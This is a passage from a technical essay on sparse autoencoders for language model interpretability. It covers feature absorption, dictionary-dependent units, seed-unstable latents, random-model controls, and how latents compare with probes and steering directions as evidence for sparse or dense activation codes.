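p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability of both features and p₁₀ the probability of f₁ alone. If we hold the atoms to length 1, as most autoencoders do, the cost becomes

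p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

The loss falls by a smaller amount, but it keeps falling all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so training still pushes toward complete absorption.

This example had no superposition, because its four features had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder had exactly four latents, and it recovered all four features when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one. It was weaker when the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time. The general latent's strength was then 1.00 without the specific feature and 0.67 with it.

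Absorption is poor evidence of a dense code, because it occurs even when the features are linear, sparse and perpendicular. It does weaken the claim that each atom is an intelligible unit. The absorbed dictionary is sparser because it represents the word "short" with one active atom, instead of separate atoms for "short" and "starts with S". Anyone who defines a model's features as the atoms of its sparsest dictionary therefore has to accept "starts with S, except in the word 'short'" as a feature.

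Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of autoencoders for the same pattern, using the first letters of words. They found it in every one, including some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

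The two-feature calculation doesn't explain every failure on nested features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data from a known dictionary in which one feature can be nested inside another. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary. Most of the learned atoms did not match the true ones, and no run cleanly merged the two nested features.

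### Units that depend on the dictionary

If a model had one true list of features, autoencoders of different sizes should find parts of the same list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by transplanting latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. They used eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small.

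Some transplanted latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Other transplanted latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already represented. Replacing the smaller autoencoder's corresponding latents with these, instead of adding them, improved reconstruction on average.

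The sparse hypothesis predicts the first group, since a larger dictionary has room for rarer features. The second group is harder to explain if latents are self-contained atoms, because some of its latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, as if they combined them.

To break such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It described each of 49,152 atoms as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, electricity and space, and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's parts picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

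The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, whereas the best four of 2,304 fixed random directions would explain about 5% of the variance of random vectors in 768 dimensions. The atoms clearly share parts, though a random control with the same covariance would be a fairer comparison, because training would raise the 5% figure and real atoms aren't spread evenly.

Four parts out of 2,304 is still a sparse description of a latent, so shared parts are not evidence of a dense code. Absorption would also produce them, since an atom for "Einstein" that has absorbed "starts with E" will contain that feature's direction. But the description becomes less sparse at the second level. The large dictionary had about 42 active latents per input, or 0.09% of its total. With four parts each, they could involve up to 170 of the 2,304 shared directions, or 7%. So how sparse the activations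 are depends on the level at which we describe them, much as it did in the 12-factor example.

Makelov and colleagues ran into the same problem in a task where they knew which variables mattered. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. They described the activations with one atom for the single name, one for the repeated name and one for the order of the two. They point out that other dictionaries could work almost as well. For example, a dictionary could have an atom for each gender plus a small correction for each name, or it could represent every name as the sum of two atoms shared with other names. The autoencoders they trained mostly learned dictionaries like this last one.

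In one attention head, the autoencoders found a latent for nearly every name in the first role but for at most 22 of the 216 names in the second. Makelov and colleagues could not fix this with dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents or a training set larger than the number of possible name combinations. They then built artificial vectors, each the sum of one long vector and one shorter one, and the autoencoders also had trouble finding the shorter ones. Every input in that test had exactly two active features, so a difference in length can be enough to hide a sparse feature. The effect faded when they accepted looser matches.

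The encoder's design also matters. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each common design can detect only concepts with a certain shape. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't pick out a cluster surrounded by others. A design that keeps a fixed number of latents active does badly when some concepts occupy more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues propose an encoder that measures distances to learned points, which found clusters that the others missed. This result counts against the older encoders, but it isn't evidence for atoms, because a method that covers the data with local patches could cover a dense cloud too.

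### Latents that change with the seed

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often latents reappear when only the random seed changes. The study used 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each, trained on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. It counted a latent as reappearing in another run if the latent's atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any atom in that run. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

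The individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable groups in other runs well. The unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones (an effective 59 to 65% of the layer's width, compared with 80 to 81%).

A dense subspace would produce this pattern. If its factors are close to Gaussian, it has no preferred axes, so each run learns different axes for the same subspace.

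Gerasimov and colleagues themselves show that sparse features can also produce the pattern. They made artificial data in which each input was the sum of eight of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had ordinary directions, and the other 20 were crowded into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though only 1.6 of them were active on an average input. Features packed that tightly are hard to tell apart even when they are sparse.

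Curved features are a third possibility, since each run could divide a curve at different points. A fourth, less interesting possibility is that the runs share directions because they all fit the same activations. The activations vary more in some directions than in others, and even badly chosen atoms would tend to favour the high-variance ones. To rule this out, one could compare the shared subspace with the one spanned by random directions drawn with the activations' covariance. Part of the difference in dimension may also come from the number of latents, since there are about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones.

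If the unstable latents do cover a dense subspace, it is a minor one. An unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens on average, so only about three of the 64 active latents on a typical token are unstable. Removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly mention word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A larger dense component could still be in the residual, where this comparison can't detect it.

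Instability also depends heavily on the design of the autoencoder:

| How the autoencoder limits activity | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Fixed number | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Fixed number | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Fixed number | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| Learned thresholds | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

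The designs in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, but one has three times as many unstable latents as the other, so much of the instability must come from the method. Longer training helps, but about 8% of the latents remained unstable even with ten times the usual amount of data. The rise from 5.3% to 11.8% as the fixed number grows would make sense if the extra latents went to a part of the activations without preferred axes. But Bal's toy model also lost its true features when more latents could be active, even though its data were sparse.

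### Autoencoders with nothing to find

If a method finds meaningful features in everything it is applied to, finding them in a particular model doesn't show that the model contains them. Two of the controls mentioned earlier test whether sparse autoencoders have this problem. One trains autoencoders on a transformer with random weights, and the other, from Korznikov and colleagues, uses autoencoders whose atoms stay close to their random starting points.

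Both controls can score about as well as ordinary autoencoders on some common evaluations. For random transformers, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this holds for average scores in several of the settings tested.

Stability across seeds did distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. Descriptions of these latents could still score highly, however. Training therefore gives the activations preferred directions that different autoencoders recover, which a Gaussian cloud would not have.

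A random transformer isn't a clean example of a dense code, however. It still receives one token at a time, and each token has its own random vector, so the input is about as sparse as it can be. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents can't have one for each token, and different runs may learn latents for different tokens. The instability in the random model could therefore partly reflect a shortage of latents.

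A latent can fail to detect a feature even when its direction closely matches the feature's. In Bal's tests on the toy model, a well-trained autoencoder had two features out of 22 whose closely matching atom never activated when the feature was present. A badly trained one had 17. One cause was that some features were stored as antipodal pairs. Bal's comparison ignores sign, so it counts an atom for one member of a pair as a match for the other. Subtracting such an atom can still steer the model towards the second feature, but its latent is useless for monitoring that feature.

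### Probes and directions against latents

Latents often do worse than simpler tools at detecting and changing what a model represents. In the first-letter test, for example, no autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had latents that performed as well as a linear probe. One might expect latents to be the best tools for these tasks if they were the model's own units.

In text classification, the measured advantage of latents over raw activations depends on how much of the text the baseline uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which classifiers based on latents beat classifiers that used only the last token's activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) pooled latents over all the tokens of a text, and the apparent advantage shrank when they let the probe on raw activations use all the tokens too, which suggests that some of it had come from using more of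 the text.

Simple directions also tend to do better at steering. CLaS-Bench tests methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Gurgurov and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for different languages and added it to the model's activations. This scored 84.5 on a measure that combines language and relevance, while the same calculation with autoencoder latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two methods used different layers, so the latents alone may not explain the whole gap.

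Neither kind of defeat is much evidence about whether the code is dense. Suppose that "starts with S" is a sparse feature and an autoencoder has absorbed it into many word latents. The main latent might cover 80% of words beginning with S, while 100 word latents cover 0.2% each. A classifier limited to 15 latents can then identify at most 82.8% of the words. A probe on the activation vector can identify all of them from the direction they share, so it wins even though the underlying features are perfectly sparse.

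Probes also benefit from training on labelled examples of the property in question, and a probe on raw activations can use the residual, the part of the activations that the latents don't capture. We can't infer from a probe's weights whether the underlying features are sparse, because even a probe for a single sparse feature may need weights on every coordinate to cancel interference from other features.

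A more informative comparison would train one probe on all the latents and another on the residual. If a property could still be read only from the residual, however wide the dictionary and however well its training had worked on artificial data, a dense component would become a more likely explanation.

Steering results depend on which latents are chosen and how they are applied. A latent that responds to a concept in the input need not promote that concept in the output, so selecting latents by what activates them can pick the wrong ones. Some interventions also replace the whole activation vector with an edited reconstruction. This discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which harms the model even without an edit. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original vector avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that simple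 baselines beat latents at both detection and steering, but a reply from 2026 argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform such baselines.

Even if simple directions clearly outperformed sparse autoencoders, the result would not rule out either hypothesis. The difference between two averages is a single direction, so successful steering with it shows that a language can be controlled along one direction. Both the sparse hypothesis and the dense hypothesis as defined here imply this.

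### Successes that a dense account must explain

The latent for the word "short" is also one of the better examples of a latent that affects the model's output. It is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" probe. Its cosine similarity is 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it is about five times as active on this word, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed each active latent in turn, this one had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they took the probe's direction out of the latent's atom before removing the latent.

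One latent out of 16,384 supplied most of what the model needed. But the second step showed that the effect ran entirely through a direction that "short" shares with other words, which limits what we can conclude from this. A proponent of dense coding could treat that direction as the model's unit and the latent as a bundle that happens to contain it, but would still have to explain why the bundle is so compact.

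Makelov and colleagues tested whole groups of latents in the task with two names. They gave latents simple descriptions, such as a particular name in a particular role, and scored how well each description predicted the latent's activity. They then replaced only the well-described latents in the heads that copy the answer, using values from a sentence with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the new answer, but it mostly kept the old one when they replaced all the other latents instead. A handful of describable latents thus carried the answer, though these autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this kind, with names from a fixed list.

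Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample, also by Makelov and colleagues, which we can reduce to two coordinates. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers. The second is always zero but would affect later layers if it changed. Suppose we start from (1, 0) and copy the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from a second input, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The output changes through a coordinate that the model never normally uses, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal represents the concept. Removing a latent that is already active, as in the test with "short", is less open to this objection because it takes away something that was there.

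The hardest result for a purely dense account to explain is that about half of the latents recur in nearly every run, even with different seeds. These latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. They are unlikely to match by chance, because in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the closest of 16,384 random atoms, and a match requires 0.7.

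Dense factors can have preferred axes if they are far from Gaussian, for example if each is always +1 or −1. A latent that tracked one such factor would be active on about half of tokens, but stable latents are active on only 0.44% of tokens on average. To be active that rarely, a latent would have to represent a particular combination of about eight factors, since 1/2⁸ is 0.39%.

An autoencoder could learn combinations of that kind, but different runs should then combine different factors. Take 12 independent factors in two blocks of six, with one atom for each combination within a block. There are 462 ways to form the blocks, and all give the same reconstruction and the same penalty. For a latent from one run to reappear in a second run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, at least five of the six factors in its block must be together again. Only 37 of the 462 choices meet that condition,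 so a latent would reappear about 8% of the time if the blocks in each run were random. Real factors may be correlated in ways that lead every run to the same blocks, but defenders of dense coding would have to show that they are.
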